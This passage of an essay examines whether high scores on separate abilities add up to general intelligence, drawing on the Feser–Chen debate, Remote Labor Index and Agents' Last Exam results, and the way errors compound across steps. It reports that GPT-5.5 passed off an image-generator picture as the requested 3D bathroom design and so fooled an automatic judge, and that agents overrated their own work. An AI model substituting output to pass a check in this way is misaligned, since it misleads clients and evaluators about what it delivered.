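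Fourati defends his measure by noting that its result for GPT-5, 24, is close to the model's scores of 10 to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas the arithmetic mean, 58, is not. This is weak support, because a test's designers decide how hard it is, and GPT-5 would have scored close to the arithmetic mean on an easier set of puzzles. He also argues that abilities must reinforce one another because people's scores on them are correlated, but Thomson's model of overlapping elements shows that scores can be correlated without reinforcement.

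The right mean depends on the use. A firm that can send each job to whichever system does it best is little affected by one system's weak spot, so the arithmetic mean may suit it. But the doctor needs most of her abilities for the same patient. If the ten scores in the example were the chances of getting ten necessary steps right, and the steps were independent, the system would get all ten right only about 4% of the time (0.9⁹ × 0.1), which is far below all three means.

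### Whether a long enough list amounts to intelligence

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In their view, this requires enough breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and strong enough performance within each field. They judge what is enough by comparing the system with clear cases of intelligence, and they don't require a machine to work like a brain.

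Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replies that the definition is circular if a "cognitive" task is just one that takes intelligence. He also says it is too broad because it would count a good imitation of intelligence as intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. In his third objection, the most relevant to lists of abilities, he thinks skill at mathematics, language and science results from intelligence but isn't what intelligence is. He compares this to water, which is clear, and liquid at room temperature, because of its chemical composition, though those properties aren't what make it water. In his view, immaturity or brain damage can prevent intelligence from producing these skills, so someone can be intelligent and still lack them.

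For Feser, intelligence consists of the "interconnected capacities" to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. This is also a list of abilities, but the definition depends mostly on their being interconnected. Feser's distinction between intelligence and its effects is reasonable, but the effects can still be evidence of intelligence. Someone who finds a clear liquid in a mountain stream has good reason to think it is water. Feser replies that we know computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so whatever they produce is a simulation. He compares this to a stage magician's tricks, which we know aren't magic however good they look.

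If that argument works, no test result could show that a machine was intelligent, and the objections to the list are unnecessary. If it fails, the objections show only that Chen and his colleagues haven't proved their case. Feser also thinks more data or better algorithms could fix the mistakes that give a program away, but would only make the simulation more convincing. So it doesn't follow from his view that a machine with high scores on separate abilities will fail at whole jobs.

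Others disagree about which standard to apply, not about what machines can do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human test profiles, levels of capability or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

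### Paid projects from start to finish

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index to test AI on whole pieces of work, because they couldn't tell from high scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning how much paid work AI could do. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, including animations, floor plans, sound effects and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent (a model that can use software and act over many steps) gets the client's brief and files, and human experts compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as being at least as good as the freelancer's.

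The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Many failures were ones that a test of knowledge would not reveal. Some agents delivered videos that stopped partway through, files that wouldn't open, or views of a house whose design changed from one to the next. The most common problem was amateurish work, found in 45.6% of failures.

Scores have since risen fast. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Within about a year of the first results, whole projects were no longer beyond AI agents.

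Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. The earliest agents could spend at most $30 per project. For the July tests, the researchers allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, with up to 24 hours and a computer with over 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The model still matters a great deal, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 (8.3%) in a similar set-up.

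The index also leaves out a lot of what people do at work, including physical labour, talking to clients and anything whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Hong (2026), their colleague at the research organisation Epoch AI, gave six models some of Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

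A system can also do most of a job and still fail it. *Agents' Last Exam* is a set of long professional tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for 122 of them. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages a score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. Opus 5.5 averages 71.6% and passes 43.4%. The gap between average score and pass rate presumably comes from partly correct work, which may be useful to a colleague who can finish it but not to a client who expected a finished job.

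### Research and a software port

AI agents can do the technical work that a research project requires without producing acceptable research. In a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and both models have newer successors.

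The other case, a port of the JavaScript tool Bun, went much better. Porting means moving a program to a different language or system, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described needing only one engineer to supervise the AI. A port is a large job, but it is unusually easy to check because the new program can be compared with the old one. Open-ended research has no such reference, so somebody has to judge whether a result is interesting and whether the evidence supports it. The engineer's role in the port also matters, since noticing one mistake early can save a great deal of work.

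More recent models can manage some loosely specified jobs without that help. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions. The model worked out from the keyboard's own software how to control the lights and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six playable games, all on the first attempt. He calls the model "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This was one user's informal trial, but it required the model to choose its own goals, find missing information and make the pieces work together.

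### Why good parts can make a poor whole

Small error rates add up over a long job, as they did when five machines each handled one step of a patient's treatment. If a system has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will complete ten steps without error about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and twenty steps about 36% of the time. In an office-work example from the consultancy Signal65, a model that completes 98.6% of single jobs finishes about 90% of five-step workflows. Multiplying the single-job rate across five steps would give 93%, and the firm attributes the further drop to the extra steps of retrieving information.

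A system that can do every part of a job may still fail at the whole job, so inferring that it can do the job because it can do the parts is the fallacy of composition. Explaining such a failure doesn't require a mysterious property of the whole, and it would be equally wrong to conclude from the failure that the job has no parts.

Checking can remove much of the problem. If the system notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten succeed in about 98% of cases. If it notices only half its failures, all ten succeed in about 77% of cases. So the ability to notice mistakes, which might be a single line under metacognition on DeepMind's list, can matter more to the finished job than a few extra points on any other ability.

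The second agent in the July tests did this kind of checking. The researchers had found that agents rated their own work too highly, so this critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results, though its published scores don't separate the critic's effect from that of newer models and better tools.

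An AI judge with the same weaknesses as the AI it assesses will miss the same mistakes. The researchers also built an automatic judge to replace the human experts and calibrated it on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the experts passed 6.25%. One project required GPT-5.5 to design a bathroom as a 3D model and provide realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and view the design from different angles, and current agents are bad at operating that sort of software.

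Retrying can also help to show whether a system fails because it is unreliable or because it lacks an ability. Suppose two systems each finish 60% of their ten-step jobs. The first makes random slips along the way. The second does nine steps perfectly, but in 40% of jobs the tenth requires something it can't do at all. If each gets up to three attempts at a job, and a reliable inspector says when to stop, the first will finish about 94% of its jobs and the second still only 60%.

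On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stays level or rises slightly as projects take people longer. If unreliability were the whole explanation for their failures, the rate should fall, assuming that longer projects have more steps. The researchers mention that agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but can't yet transcribe music or try out a game as it runs, both of which can be quick for a professional. This looks more like the result of uneven abilities than of errors building up over many steps.

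Missing knowledge may be part of it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) traces about three quarters of the failures of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent lacked specialist knowledge, since it tended to write a makeshift program where a professional would have used the standard software. But an agent can also know about the right software and fail to use it, just as GPT-5 could hold back from giving advice but usually didn't until told to. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving the agent either the relevant facts or only a reminder, and seeing which helps.

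Other failures look more like weak integration. An agent may have the skills to draw a convincing house from the front and from the side, but produce two views that don't show the same house. Still others come from poor tools, as when an agent delivers a file in the wrong format because it can't open the program that makes the right one. Such a failure doesn't show that the agent lacks skill, just as poor results with blunt instruments wouldn't show that a surgeon lacks it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with its tools for this reason, although they admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

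Someone who holds the whole-organism objection could say that the gap exists because the capacity to do a job isn't made of separate parts. That would be a good explanation if the gap remained after engineers had supplied the missing knowledge, better tools and a competent critic. On freelance projects, however, it has shrunk from 97.5% of projects to 58.7% in about thirteen months. Someone who believes in lists of abilities can also explain away failures, by saying that the list left something out whenever a system with high scores fails at a job. To support that claim, they have to name the missing ability, test for it separately, and show that systems which have it do better at the job.

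The projects in the index are also a favorable test of the view that work can be split into separate abilities. Before an agent sees a project, a client has decided what he wants, written it down and collected the files, and the instructions don't change partway through. The doctor, by contrast, had to work out for herself that her patient's condition was an emergency when he told her that his pain was "not too bad".
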